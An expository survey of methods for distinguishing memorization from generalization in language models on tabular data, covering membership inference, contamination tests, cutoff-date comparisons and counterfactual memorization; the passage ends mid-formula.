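*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* tests single passages instead of whole files. It combines its ratio, which separates common endings from unusual ones, with a minimum probability. If a training passage begins with p and ends with s, the ending counts as memorized when it meets two conditions:

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

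Under the first condition, the model must be reasonably likely to write the ending after its original beginning. The threshold m is 0.01 for four-token endings and 0.0001 for 50-token endings. In the second condition, P(s) is the ending's average probability after each of 5,000 random samples of the training text. The paper sets n for each model to the average ratio for stock phrases such as "I look forward to hearing from you soon".

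With invented probabilities, the method might give these results for three values in the first row of Adult Income:

| Value | After its own row | Average after other rows | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income label, "<=50K" | 0.95 | 0.76 | 1.25 |
| Education code, "13" | 0.99 | 0.16 | 6 |
| Final weight, "77516" | 0.30 | 0.00003 | 10,000 |

All three values meet the first condition. The model is least likely to write the weight, but only the weight has a ratio that learning can't explain. The label is common throughout the table, and thousands of rows pair the code with the word "Bachelors". Any n between 6 and 10,000 would separate the weight from the other two.

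In this example, the other beginnings are rows of the same table. The paper samples them from the training text in general, which makes sense for prose but would be a mistake here. The string "<=50K" is extremely improbable after a random web page, so its ratio would be huge for any model with knowledge of the table's format. Learning, and even knowledge of the allowed values, would then look like memorization.

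Even with the right rows, a high ratio can reflect learning instead of memorization. Some tables have columns that can be calculated exactly from others, such as body mass index from height and weight. A model that can do the arithmetic assigns the correct index a high probability after its own row and a low one after other rows, so the ratio is high even if the model has retained nothing from the table. As in feature completion, the method works best on values that the rest of the row doesn't determine.

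Comparing probabilities can also miss memorization. For example, GPT-4 memorized weights but attached them to the wrong people. Values like these are probable after many different rows, which raises P(s) and lowers the ratio. The method detects a link between a value and its own row, so it misses values that the model has memorized without that link.

The paper checked the ratio against counterfactual memorization, which compares models trained with and without an example. It trained small GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text and chose 50 passages ending in names, from "United States of America", which occurs about 500 times, to "Starlicide", which occurs once. For each passage, it trained another model without that passage. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, so each accounts for about half the variation in the other. That is enough to rank passages roughly, but 50 passages is a small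 sample, and the paper calls the experiment a proof of concept.

Between 55 and 90 percent of supposedly memorized sequences were statistically common, depending on the type of text. The share was highest for four-token names, many of them of famous people and places. In a separate collection of 50-token endings that each occur only once in the training text, about 40 percent were common. The result is not very sensitive to the threshold, since the count for four-token names stayed stable until n fell by more than half.

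### Guessing what was in the training data

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a given example was in a model's training data. Examples in the training data are called members. Each method, or attack, scores every example and classifies those with high scores as members. The usual measure of success is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

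The simplest attack uses the model's average log probability as the score. Predictable examples also score high, whether or not they are members. A row of −9s in FICO, for example, would get a high score from a model that had never trained on it. Other attacks try to correct for predictability. One divides the score by the size of the text after compression with zlib. Another, Min-K%, averages only the least probable tokens, which in a row of Adult Income would often be those of the final weight. A third subtracts the log probability that a second model assigns, as in the reference-model definition of memorization.

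Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and public training data. The AUC was below 0.6 on every kind of text except computer code. They suggest two reasons. First, the models were trained roughly once on an enormous amount of text, which leaves little trace of any one document. Second, members and non-members shared a lot of text. About a third of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training data also appeared somewhere in it.

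A model can learn a dataset very well and still produce a membership inference result near chance. If a model had learned the joint distribution of a table perfectly but retained no rows, it would predict new rows from the same population as well as the rows it trained on, and the AUC would be 0.5. Membership inference is designed to detect what a model retained about particular examples, so a result near chance cannot show that the model learned nothing from them.

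Comparing probabilities may also miss what the model retained. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, with extra documents inserted. They paired the documents by source, length and difficulty, then inserted one of each pair at random. They compared the resulting model with the developer's own version, which was trained on the same data except for the replaced passages.

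One exposure raised a document's log probability by 0.032 bits per token more than its partner's. This is tiny, but the inserted document gained more in 85 percent of 4,832 pairs. How much of the effect an attack could detect depended on the reference model:

| Reference model | AUC | Pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None (average log probability only) | 0.52 | – |
| The model before this training stage | 0.60 | 87 |
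| A model trained on the same data in a different order | 0.75 | 14 |
| The developer's version, without the documents | 0.77 | 13 |

Anyone using only the first method would have concluded that the training left almost no trace. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed to detect the insertion of a whole collection 80 percent of the time, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

The experiment also shows both learning and memorization. The model's predictions improved by 0.061 bits per token on scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had not inserted, because it had trained on thousands of similar papers. Inserting a paper added only a further 0.033 bits. Without matched non-members, an attack that compared the two models would mostly have measured the general improvement from learning and counted it as evidence of membership.

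### Differences that imitate membership

For most models, researchers don't have a random sample of text that was left out of training, so many have used text written after the model's training ended. But newer text differs in topics and vocabulary, and an attack can succeed by detecting that difference. When Duan and colleagues kept the same model and members but replaced their Wikipedia non-members with articles from August 2023 or later, the AUC of one attack rose from 0.58 to 0.80.

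Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how serious the problem was by building classifiers that never used the model. On a popular dataset of Wikipedia articles, the best published attack identified 43 percent of members while wrongly flagging 5 percent of non-members. A rule that only looked for dates in the text identified 52 percent, and a classifier based on word counts identified 95 percent. Such "blind" classifiers beat the best published results on all eight datasets examined.

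Such differences can also make an attack look worse. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on carefully matched and poorly matched sets of members and non-members. On mathematical web pages, poor matching raised the AUC of the simplest attack by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib attack by 0.31. A published score from a mismatched dataset is therefore hard to correct.

Tables are especially hard to test because publishers usually post them whole. If a model trained on all of Adult Income, there are no non-member rows left. Rows from a later census would show higher wages, so a blind classifier could recognize many of them. In *Tab-MIA*, German, Antebi and colleagues (2025) used artificial tables from GPT-4o mini as non-members for a set of Wikipedia tables. They reported an AUC of up to 0.72 on models they had not trained further, which they interpret as likely memorization.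 But real tables may simply be more predictable than invented ones, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Stronger attacks in 2025 and 2026

The early results may have been weak because the attacks were poor or because the models retained too little to detect. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this with a computationally intensive attack that compares the target with 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of the data. Their models had up to a billion parameters. The attack clearly beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the models were trained for one pass over a typical amount of data. After ten passes, the AUC reached 0.80.

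Hayes and colleagues also examined the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked as most likely to be members. Of these, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected by chance. Extracting any of the 713 was impractical, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success. Probabilities can therefore reveal memorization that a completion test would almost certainly miss.

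In October 2026, attacks that needed much less computation were about as accurate on larger models. Shi and colleagues ran 18 of them on versions of OLMo 2 with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The best, including the old zlib attack, averaged an AUC of 0.68. Results improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off. The attacks did much better on curated mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the zlib attack reached an AUC of 0.99 with the largest model. Repetition in the training data did not explain the gap, since some web text that appeared more often was much harder to detect.

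Even an attack with a decent AUC is unreliable for showing that a particular document was in the training data. With their best reference model and their main score, Banaei and colleagues identified only 3.8 percent of members when they allowed 1 percent of non-members to be flagged. At those rates, if one document in 500 were a member, more than 99 percent of the flagged documents would be non-members. Repetition makes members much easier to identify. For scientific papers, the share of members identified rose from 6 percent after one exposure to 79 percent after eight. Most of the average effect also remained after the training that turns a base model into a chat model.

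Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference works on large language models only when it combines evidence from many documents. A table is a collection of rows, and a popular table has many copies, so it should be easier to detect than a single row. But combining evidence doesn't prevent errors when the non-members come from a different kind of source. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers that they had never inserted into the training data with non-members from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as members more than 99.9 percent of the time.

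### Membership inference on tables

The clearest results on tables come from fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on a small dataset. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuned models are much more vulnerable, because fine-tuning often repeats a small dataset several times. German and colleagues fine-tuned four models on half of each of several tables and kept the other half as non-members. This split avoids the problem of dates and invented rows.

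The AUC of their best attack on Adult Income rose from 0.54–0.55 after one pass through the data to 0.64–0.72 after three. On California Housing, it rose from 0.54–0.59 to 0.74–0.88. A plausible reason for the difference is that the rows of Adult Income are much more alike, so each has less distinctive content that could show whether the model was trained on it.

The AUC also depended on the format of the data. For one model fine-tuned on California Housing, it was 0.93 when each value followed its column name and a colon, and 0.55 when the same data was in JSON, which has more punctuation. In another experiment, the AUC of an attack on Wikipedia tables dropped from 0.85 to 0.69 when the attack used a different format from the one in training. Someone who tests a model with a CSV file may therefore underestimate what it retained from a web page with the same rows.

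These scores are for blocks of 20 rows, and they show that the model retained something about a block. That could be a few unusual values or a little about every row. An attack that identifies the block correctly doesn't show that the model has memorized any particular person's record.

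## Altered copies and datasets released after training

A researcher without access to a model's token probabilities can still test for memorization by comparing the model's accuracy on original and slightly altered data. Raising a patient's body mass index from 33.6 to 33.9 hardly changes the risk of diabetes, so a model that predicts diabetes from the measurements should be about as accurate after the change. A model that recalls the diagnosis from a memorized record may not recognize the altered version, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the model was relying on memorization.

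Researchers also compare data from before and after a model's training, since a model can't have memorized figures that did not exist yet.

Both designs score the model on an ordinary task, such as predicting a diagnosis, so they also roughly show how much memorization raises benchmark scores. The record tests don't, because a model may have memorized a table without using it to make predictions.

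### Four versions of the same table

In their follow-up, Bordt and colleagues presented ten tables to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in four formats. For the first flower in Iris, the sepal length looks like this:

| Format | Sepal length | Prompt names the dataset | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | sepal_length = 5.1 | Yes | – |
| Perturbed | sepal_length = 5.2 | Yes | Digits differ slightly, and new names and ID numbers replace the real ones |
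| Task | Length of Sepal (cm) = 5.21 | No | Columns and categories have new wording, and numbers have two decimal places |
| Statistical | X1 = 2.65 | No | Columns have no names, and numbers are on an artificial scale |

The perturbed format removes the exact values that a model could use to recognize a row. The task format also removes the dataset's name and original wording, which makes the table itself harder to recognize, but the columns keep their meaning. Only the statistical format removes that meaning, so the model can no longer use its world knowledge or what it learned from the dataset. For example, a learned link between glucose and diabetes doesn't help when the column is named X2.

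Bordt and colleagues ran two conventional methods on every version to check that the prediction problem stayed the same. The accuracy of one, logistic regression, changed by at most about one percentage point.

Each prompt gave a language model 20 rows with their answers, then a new row whose answer it had to predict. Each answer appeared among the 20 rows about as often as in the full table. These are GPT-4's accuracies on nine of the tables, in percent. The first five tables are familiar, and GPT-4 had at least partly memorized them. No test had found memorized rows from the other four.

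| Table | Original | Perturbed | Task | Statistical | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle Titanic | 96 | 82 | 80 | 65 | 79 |
| Adult Income | 81 | 81 | 79 | 63 | 86 |
| OpenML Diabetes | 74 | 73 | 73 | 62 | 78 |
| Wine | 96 | 95 | 87 | 90 | 98 |
| Iris | 99 | 95 | 95 | 92 | 97 |
| ACS Income (2022 survey) | 78 | 78 | 77 | 57 | 80 |
| Intensive-care patients | 69 | 71 | 71 | 55 | 77 |
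| FICO | 67 | 67 | 68 | 59 | 70 |
| ACS Travel (2022 survey) | 62 | 62 | 65 | 48 | 64 |

On the familiar tables, GPT-4's average accuracy fell from 89 percent in the original format to 83 percent in the task format. On the four new tables, it rose from 69 to 70 percent. The new tables serve as a control because rewording a prompt can change a model's accuracy for reasons unrelated to memory. If the new wording were just harder to understand, accuracy should have fallen on both groups.

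The reformatting also changed how GPT-4 compared with conventional methods. In the original format, GPT-4 beat logistic regression by 17 points on Titanic and by two on Iris. Bordt and colleagues write that it won on three tables, but their figures show only these two. In the task format, its only lead on a familiar table was one point on Titanic. The researchers note that without checking for memorization, they might have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 often outperforms traditional algorithms.

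### How much memorization adds to a score

GPT-4 lost an average of six points on the familiar tables when only digits and identifiers changed, but the loss varied widely between tables. Titanic accounts for 70 percent of the total loss. GPT-4 lost nothing on Adult Income, as one would expect if it had not memorized that table's rows beyond the first few.

We can estimate how often GPT-4 recalled a passenger's fate. Suppose it is always right when it recalls the row, which happens for a share r of passengers, and is right 82 percent of the time otherwise. Then

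r + (1 − r) × 0.82 = 0.96

and r is about 0.78. Part of this may be history and not the table, since the perturbed format replaces the passengers' names and some of them appear in books about the disaster.

The result for OpenML Diabetes was very different. GPT-4 could supply 97 percent of that table's family-history scores, so it had memorized most of the records. But it predicted only 74 percent of the diagnoses correctly, fewer than logistic regression did, and changing the digits lowered its accuracy by one point. If it had recalled even half of the diagnoses, its accuracy would have been about 86 percent. One possible reason is that the prompt described the model as a doctor and asked for its "best overall prediction", which may have led GPT-4 to judge each case from the measurements without retrieving the record.

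Other models also failed to benefit from what they had memorized. GPT-3.5 could name 95 percent of the Titanic passengers from the rest of their rows, but its accuracy fell only from 81 percent in the original format to 78 percent after perturbation. The accuracy of Gemma 2 27B, which could complete random Titanic rows, fell from 81 to 80 percent.

Models can lose accuracy on altered copies without having memorized many records. Bordt and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 70B, which lost about three points on average between the original and task formats, the same as GPT-3.5. It lost five points on Adult Income, where no tested model had recalled any random rows. This loss came when the wording changed, not when the digits changed, so Llama may have learned patterns that it could apply only to the original column names and codes. Similarly, eight of the nine points GPT-4 lost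 on Wine were lost at the task step.

A drop in accuracy therefore shows that something about the original format helped the model, but doesn't measure how many rows it memorized. The absence of a drop is only weak evidence that the model memorized nothing. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that the familiar and new tables also differ in other ways, and that inserting datasets into the training text at random would have been better.

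### World knowledge and the examples in the prompt

Switching from the task format to the statistical format, which removes the meaning of the columns, lowered GPT-4's average accuracy by 15 points on the four new tables and by eight on the five familiar ones. Recall of rows can't explain much of the loss on the new tables, so GPT-4 had probably been using world knowledge. The exception was Spaceship Titanic, where accuracy held up in the statistical format, probably because the table describes invented events and world knowledge was of little use to begin with.

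What remains in the statistical format is the ability to find a pattern in the 20 examples. To measure this directly, Bordt and colleagues generated artificial problems that no model could have trained on. Each row is a list of d random numbers, x, and its label depends on a hidden list of weights, z:

y = 1 if x₁z₁ + x₂z₂ + … + x_d z_d ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about as well as logistic regression with two columns and 20 examples, but fell behind as the number of columns grew. With eight columns and 200 examples, GPT-4 roughly matched a simple method that copies the label of the most similar example, but logistic regression did better. GPT-3.5 barely improved with more examples.

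Most real tables have more than two columns, so a good prediction from 20 examples probably relies heavily on world knowledge. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) found that world knowledge can also help with technical data. Without seeing any examples, nine models estimated the antiviral potency of molecules from a dataset released after their training. Their estimates had a median correlation of 0.37 with the real values but matched the first three digits only 0.13 percent of the time.

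Many alterations remove both world knowledge and recognition, so the two losses are easy to confuse. *LLM-ACES* (2026) used a model to find the equations behind sets of measurements. Replacing meaningful names with generic labels reduced exact recoveries from 17 to 2 out of 63. The names could have helped the model recall a textbook equation or identify the kind of system. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) hid column and label names on newer tables, including two synthetic ones from 2025, and accuracy fell there too. Memorization of old benchmarks is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

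*Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (2026) instead replaced every number with its decile, a rank from 0 to 9, and told the model what the ranks meant. On the tables where the language model had beaten chance, its accuracy fell almost to chance, while a logistic regression trained on the same ranks lost at most 0.09 AUC. This is weaker evidence of recognition than it looks, because ranks also hide the actual level. A rank of 7 for blood glucose, for example, doesn't show whether the level is medically high. Small changes to the digits, as in the perturbed format, avoid this problem because they keep each value on its natural scale. Another problem, noted in the study, is that the most popular tables were also the ones on which the model had done well, so they had the most accuracy to lose.

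Another test uses misleading examples. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) altered the prompt so that any method that inferred its answers from the prompt would score about zero against the original labels. Conventional methods scored zero, but a language model still recovered the original labels almost perfectly for Iris and a breast cancer table, and recovered many of the labels for two other tables.

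The study attributes this to prior knowledge of the datasets. The result rules out inference from the prompt, but it doesn't show whether the model used memorized rows, a learned distribution or world knowledge. Anyone who knows that *setosa* irises have small petals could ignore the misleading examples and label most of those flowers correctly, as long as the names were still visible.

### Before and after the training cutoff

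A model's training cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. It creates a natural comparison for data that grows day by day, such as share prices. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4, whose cutoff was in 2021, the value of a financial series on 20 consecutive days and asked for the next one. These are its average errors, with each day's error capped at 2 percent:

| Series | GPT-4, 2020 | GPT-4, 2022 | Repeating yesterday's value, 2022 |
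|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar to yuan | 0.13% | 0.32% | 0.24% |
| US dollar to euro | 0.14% | 0.59% | 0.44% |
| NASDAQ index | 0.07% | 1.30% | 1.20% |
| MSCI World index | 0.30% | 1.03% | 0.92% |
| Netflix shares | 0.25% | 1.60% | 1.47% |

In 2022, GPT-4 did worse on every series than someone who repeated the previous day's figure. Its errors were smaller in 2020, averaging 0.07 percent on the NASDAQ index. GPT-4 almost certainly recalled those index values, since 2020 included the crash at the start of the pandemic and a calmer market therefore can't explain such small errors.

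Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested recall more directly by giving GPT-4o only the name of an economic series and a date. The unemployment rates it gave were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for months before its October 2023 cutoff and 0.26 points for months after it. The error on GDP growth rose from 0.15 points to 0.95. For monthly changes in US payrolls, the average error was 0.00 percent over the ten years before the cutoff and 97 percent after it.

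Telling a model to ignore what happened after a given date does not reliably stop it from using that knowledge. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010, but for the years between then and its actual training cutoff, it still judged correctly 98 percent of the time whether GDP growth exceeded 2.5 percent. After the actual cutoff, its accuracy was 40 percent.

Hiding names and dates was not reliable either. GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from a transcript of a call with investors that had its names, numbers, places and dates removed. It recognized every such transcript from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. In tests on tables, rewording the columns may likewise leave enough clues for a model to recognize the dataset.

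Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a model's forecasting skill cannot be determined from periods it trained on. A correct forecast may come from skill or recall, and a model that gives a wrong one may have memorized the answer but imitated a less informed forecaster. They therefore recommend testing only on a large enough sample of data from after the cutoff. Their own monthly comparison covers only 17 months after the cutoff. If a model is right 60 percent of the time, the standard error of its accuracy over 17 months is 12 percentage points, so a ten-point drop could easily go unnoticed.

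Newer models show the same pattern. *MemTrial* (2026) found that models including GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini could recall asset-class returns from before their cutoffs but hardly any from after. With the dates hidden, GPT-4.1 mini's investment choices still beat an equal split between assets by 0.13 percentage points per month in the period before its cutoff, but trailed it by 0.10 points per month afterwards. The model may have recalled the earlier returns even without dates, but different market conditions could also have contributed to such a small change.

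*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a test that doesn't require comparing two periods. The test first asks the model whether a value went up or down and uses the probability of its answer as a measure of recall. If the model's forecasts are more accurate for the events it recalls better, memory is probably helping.

*Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023), however, reported strong results for GPT-3 on series recorded after its training data ended. Daily share prices are unusually hard to predict from past prices, so GPT-4's failure on them doesn't mean it would fail on a series with a clear weekly or seasonal pattern.

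With ordinary tables, a new dataset is a weaker control than a later stretch of the same series, because it may be easier or harder than the older datasets. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) included one table released in 2026 and reported that it showed "no systematic advantage" over seven others. But memorization would favor the older tables, so the sign to look for is worse performance on the new one. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret with only one new table.

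*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects models' estimates of economic figures before their official release, so that the test data stays new for later models too.

### Multiple-choice questions about altered tables

Silvestri and colleagues (2025) used altered copies to detect contamination, including in models that cannot recite any rows. They published the work in October 2025 as *Evaluating Latent Knowledge of Public Tabular Datasets in Large Language Models* and revised it in 2026, when they tested six open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They used eight public tables and a synthetic one, each in four versions:

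- Real: the published data.
- Like: each column contains values drawn at random from the real column, so the columns are no longer related.
- Swapped: every category trades places with another in its column, and high numbers become low ones. The patterns remain but contradict common sense.
- Obfuscated: codes such as "f7" and "c9" replace the column names and categories, and the numbers stay the same.

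The model answers two kinds of question, each with five options. In a completion question, about a fifth of the values in a row are hidden, and the model chooses the right ones. In an existence question, the model sees a real row and four altered versions of it, and chooses the one that is in the dataset. Random guessing gets 20 percent on either kind. A model counts as contaminated by a table if it scores significantly above 20 percent on the real version.

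By this standard, the method found contamination on four of the eight public tables. All six models were contaminated by Adult Income and Titanic, five by a table of credit-card clients and four by Iris. The synthetic table produced no false alarms. These are the completion scores of Llama 70B, in percent:

| Table | Real | Like | Swapped | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 72 | 57 | 23 | 19 |
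| Kaggle Titanic | 57 | 54 | 12 | 28 |
| Credit-card clients | 39 | 23 | 32 | 68 |
| Iris | 53 | 25 | 12 | 17 |
| Diabetes | 18 | 18 | 14 | 42 |

A model can beat random guessing on these questions without having memorized the dataset, because general knowledge can be enough to answer some of them. One of the published Adult Income questions describes a married man with a professional-school degree who works 67 hours a week and earns more than $50,000. The options for his age and occupation are an 82-year-old office worker, three farm workers aged 37, 62 and 84, and a 39-year-old professional. Someone who had never heard of the dataset would pick the professional.

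The published existence question has a similar weakness. All five options describe an 81-year-old with a bachelor's degree, but only one has the education code for that degree, 13. A model that has learned this code can find the real row without having memorized it, so the question may well detect contamination but not memorized rows.

A model could also score well on the "like" version by choosing common values. The right answer there is a random draw from its column, so if the wrong options were drawn in the same way, no method could do better than 20 percent. Llama 70B got 57 percent on Adult Income, which means the wrong options must have been less typical than the right ones.

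Silvestri and colleagues compared the models with baselines that use the frequency of values in each column. On the completion questions, no model did significantly better than these baselines on Adult Income, but four of the six did on Titanic. The baselines treat each column separately, so a model that beats them may have learned how the columns vary together or inferred it from world knowledge. A better comparison would be a conventional classifier that predicts the hidden values from the rest of the row.

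Low scores on the altered versions are not conclusive evidence of prior exposure either. Swapping makes common sense misleading, and obfuscation removes most of the clues it needs, so both would hurt a model that relied only on world knowledge. On the credit-card table, Llama 70B did much better with meaningless names than with the real ones. Silvestri and colleagues suggest that models can exploit statistical regularities in that table's numbers. If so, a model could score well on the real version without prior exposure.

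The results also depend on how much of the row is hidden. When the questions hid half the columns instead of a fifth, Qwen 32B's completion score on the credit-card table fell from 81 to 28 percent. Silvestri and colleagues treat a failure to detect contamination as inconclusive, and the results on the diabetes table support their caution. None of the six models passed the test on this table, although Bordt and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had memorized the table's first rows.

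Silvestri and colleagues also ran the record tests, to show that older tests miss contamination. On Iris, Qwen 32B completed 182 of 250 rows exactly but got none of 250 first tokens right. These results can't both be right if they come from the same rows, because a row that is correct in full must begin with the correct token. Even guessing should have got some right, since Bordt and colleagues found that simple methods get half of the first tokens in Iris right. An error in scoring, perhaps in how the program split text into tokens, seems more likely than a real failure. The zeros on the first token test are therefore poor evidence against that test.

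Silvestri and colleagues argue that contamination is a problem even when it does not raise a model's accuracy, because a benchmark score is meant to describe performance on data the model has not seen. They did not measure how much contamination raised any model's benchmark accuracy.

### A model trained on four million tables

Tabula-8B is a version of Llama 3 8B that its developers trained further on about four million tables from the web and GitHub. They reported that its predictions from a few examples were 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate than those of leading conventional methods. They also released the training tables, so other researchers could search them directly for the test data.

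In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Aditya Gorla and Ratish Puduppully first compared Tabula-8B with a rule that always gives the most common answer, using 165 datasets from Kaggle. On a table about strokes, Tabula-8B was right 94.9 percent of the time, but so was the rule, because few people in the table had had a stroke. The model did no better than the rule on 65 of the datasets, or 39.4 percent.

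Its median lead over the rule was 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and slightly below zero on questions with several categories, but 32.6 points on questions about which quarter of the range a number fell in. Many of these tables contained share or cryptocurrency prices.

Gorla and Puduppully then searched the training tables for test data from the ten datasets with the highest accuracy, and found some form of leakage in eight. In the clearest case, a table about women's employment in the US, all 753 rows were in the training data with their answers, under slightly different column names. Tabula-8B got 99.6 percent of them right. For price tables, the training data contained the exact closing prices that the model had to place in a range. But the prompt also included each day's adjusted closing price, which is often almost identical, so the model could score high without recalling the training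 data.

A dataset from the exercise company Peloton leaked in a different way. The task was to name the weekday on which a workout took place. A search of the training data found none of the rows it looked for, but a search for one of the dates together with its weekday returned 844 matches in unrelated tables. Gorla and Puduppully call this task leakage. Under the terms used here, knowing a date's weekday is world knowledge, but it still makes the score useless as evidence that a model can analyse tables.

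To find out what the training on tables had added, they trained another copy of Llama 3 8B on 50,000 general instructions and no tables. They call this control Alpaca. On the 119 datasets with yes-or-no or categorical answers, the averages were:

| Model | Accuracy | Lead over the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.7% | −9.4 points |
| Alpaca | 58.6% | 1.6 points |
| Tabula-8B | 63.5% | 6.5 points |

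Gorla and Puduppully emphasize that Alpaca recovered 92.2 percent of Tabula-8B's performance. This ratio of their accuracies, 58.6 and 63.5 percent, makes Alpaca look better than it was, because always giving the most common answer would have been right about 57 percent of the time, which is 90 percent of Tabula-8B's accuracy. Alpaca recovered only a quarter of Tabula-8B's lead over that rule. It did recover 69 percent of Tabula-8B's improvement over the original Llama, so learning to follow instructions accounted for most of that gain.

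Tabula-8B at first had a much larger advantage over Alpaca on the questions about ranges, but most of it disappeared when Gorla and Puduppully also trained Alpaca on 10,000 examples in this format from other datasets. Tabula-8B kept an advantage of 17.9 points on 12 tables of financial data, while the two models were practically equal on the other 14 tables. This is consistent with Tabula-8B having memorized the prices, which are all over the web and which the search had found in the training data.

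The evidence is weaker for the other kinds of question. When Gorla and Puduppully left out five contaminated datasets, the share of the improvement that came from training on tables fell only from 31 to 27 percent. They had searched for leaks only among the top-performing datasets, so some of the remaining ones may also be contaminated. Training on four million tables may also have improved Tabula-8B's predictions on tables it had never seen.

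## Experiments on models whose training data is known

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-4 trained on a row of the FICO dataset that it fails to reproduce, or how many copies of the Kaggle Titanic dataset it trained on before it could reproduce the passengers. Researchers who train their own model know which texts it trained on and how often each appeared. They can also choose at random which texts to include, so that the included and excluded texts differ systematically only in whether the model trained on them. This rules out the differences in date and topic that confounded many tests of membership inference. Researchers can also train a model without a particular text to measure how well it predicts that text from the rest of its training data.

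These experiments are limited in scale because training is expensive. Their models have at most 8 billion parameters, and most were trained on far less text than commercial models are. Most of the experiments also used prose or test questions instead of tables.

### Leaving documents out

Feldman's score for label memorization compares models trained with and without an example. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended it to whole documents:

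mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

A is the training procedure and S is a random selection of documents. M is the share of tokens in document x that the model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. E is the average, taken first over selections that contain x and then over selections that don't.

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three collections (news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia), giving each model a random quarter of the collection's documents. About 100 models therefore trained on any given document and about 300 did not, so the researchers could use the same 400 models to score every document in a collection. Training separate models for each of two million documents would have been impossible.

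The models had 112 million parameters and went through their data 60 times, many more than large language models usually do. The scores can therefore be used to compare how easily different texts are memorized, but not to estimate how much a commercial model would retain. The models correctly predicted 48 percent of tokens in news articles from their training data and 31 percent in other news articles, so the average score for news was roughly 0.17.

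Unusual text scored highest. An announcement in all capital letters scored 0.65, and a recipe and a document that mixed English with Arabic each scored about 0.58. A report of a particular event, the suspension of a student in Texas, scored 0.28. Two notices about stock options, identical except for the company, dates and prices, scored lowest, at about 0.036, because models that had not trained on one notice could predict most of it from similar ones. The hardest texts also scored low, because even the models that trained on them did not learn to predict them.

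Zhang and colleagues suggest that flattened tables may score high because they look so different from ordinary English. A row of Adult Income, however, resembles the stock notices, because its format and common values appear in thousands of other rows. The final weight makes up perhaps two of the row's 50 tokens, so memorizing it perfectly would add only about 0.04 to the row's score.

What the score measures also depends on what the researcher leaves out. Leaving out one row barely affects what a model can learn from the other rows, so the score measures memorization. Leaving out the only copy of a file removes the column names, patterns and records together, so the score combines knowledge, learning and memorization.

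Duplicates lower the score, as they do Feldman's. This is useful for stock phrases, which a model would know without any particular document, but misleading for a popular table with many copies.

### How much a model can store

Morris and colleagues, who define memorization as the bits a model saves relative to a reference model, also measured how many bits a model can hold in total. They trained models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn, so any saving had to come from memorization. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from 2,048 equally likely ones, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

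Models memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total they memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters, for example, stored at most about 25 million bits, enough for 36,000 sequences. Storing each parameter with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision held no data. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the sequences.

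At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can store 3.6 billion bits. The values in the final weight column of Adult Income's training file contain at most 470,000 bits, about 0.01 percent of that. Lack of space alone therefore can't explain why GPT-4 failed to reproduce them. But these values competed for space with an enormous amount of other text, much of which was more useful for prediction or appeared more often.

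Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment on web text with duplicates removed. Predictions on new text got worse as the size of the dataset approached the model's capacity, then improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it, while memorization per example fell. They suggest that a model without enough room for individual examples has to share information between them, and so learns general patterns.

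Models trained on very small datasets could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on the largest datasets completed training sequences about as often as sequences they had never trained on, so learning could account for all their successes. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that models can complete text removed from their training data.

From the same experiments, Morris and colleagues derived a scaling law for membership inference:

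F1 = ½ × (1 + c₁ × σ(c₂ × (|D| / Capacity + c₃)))

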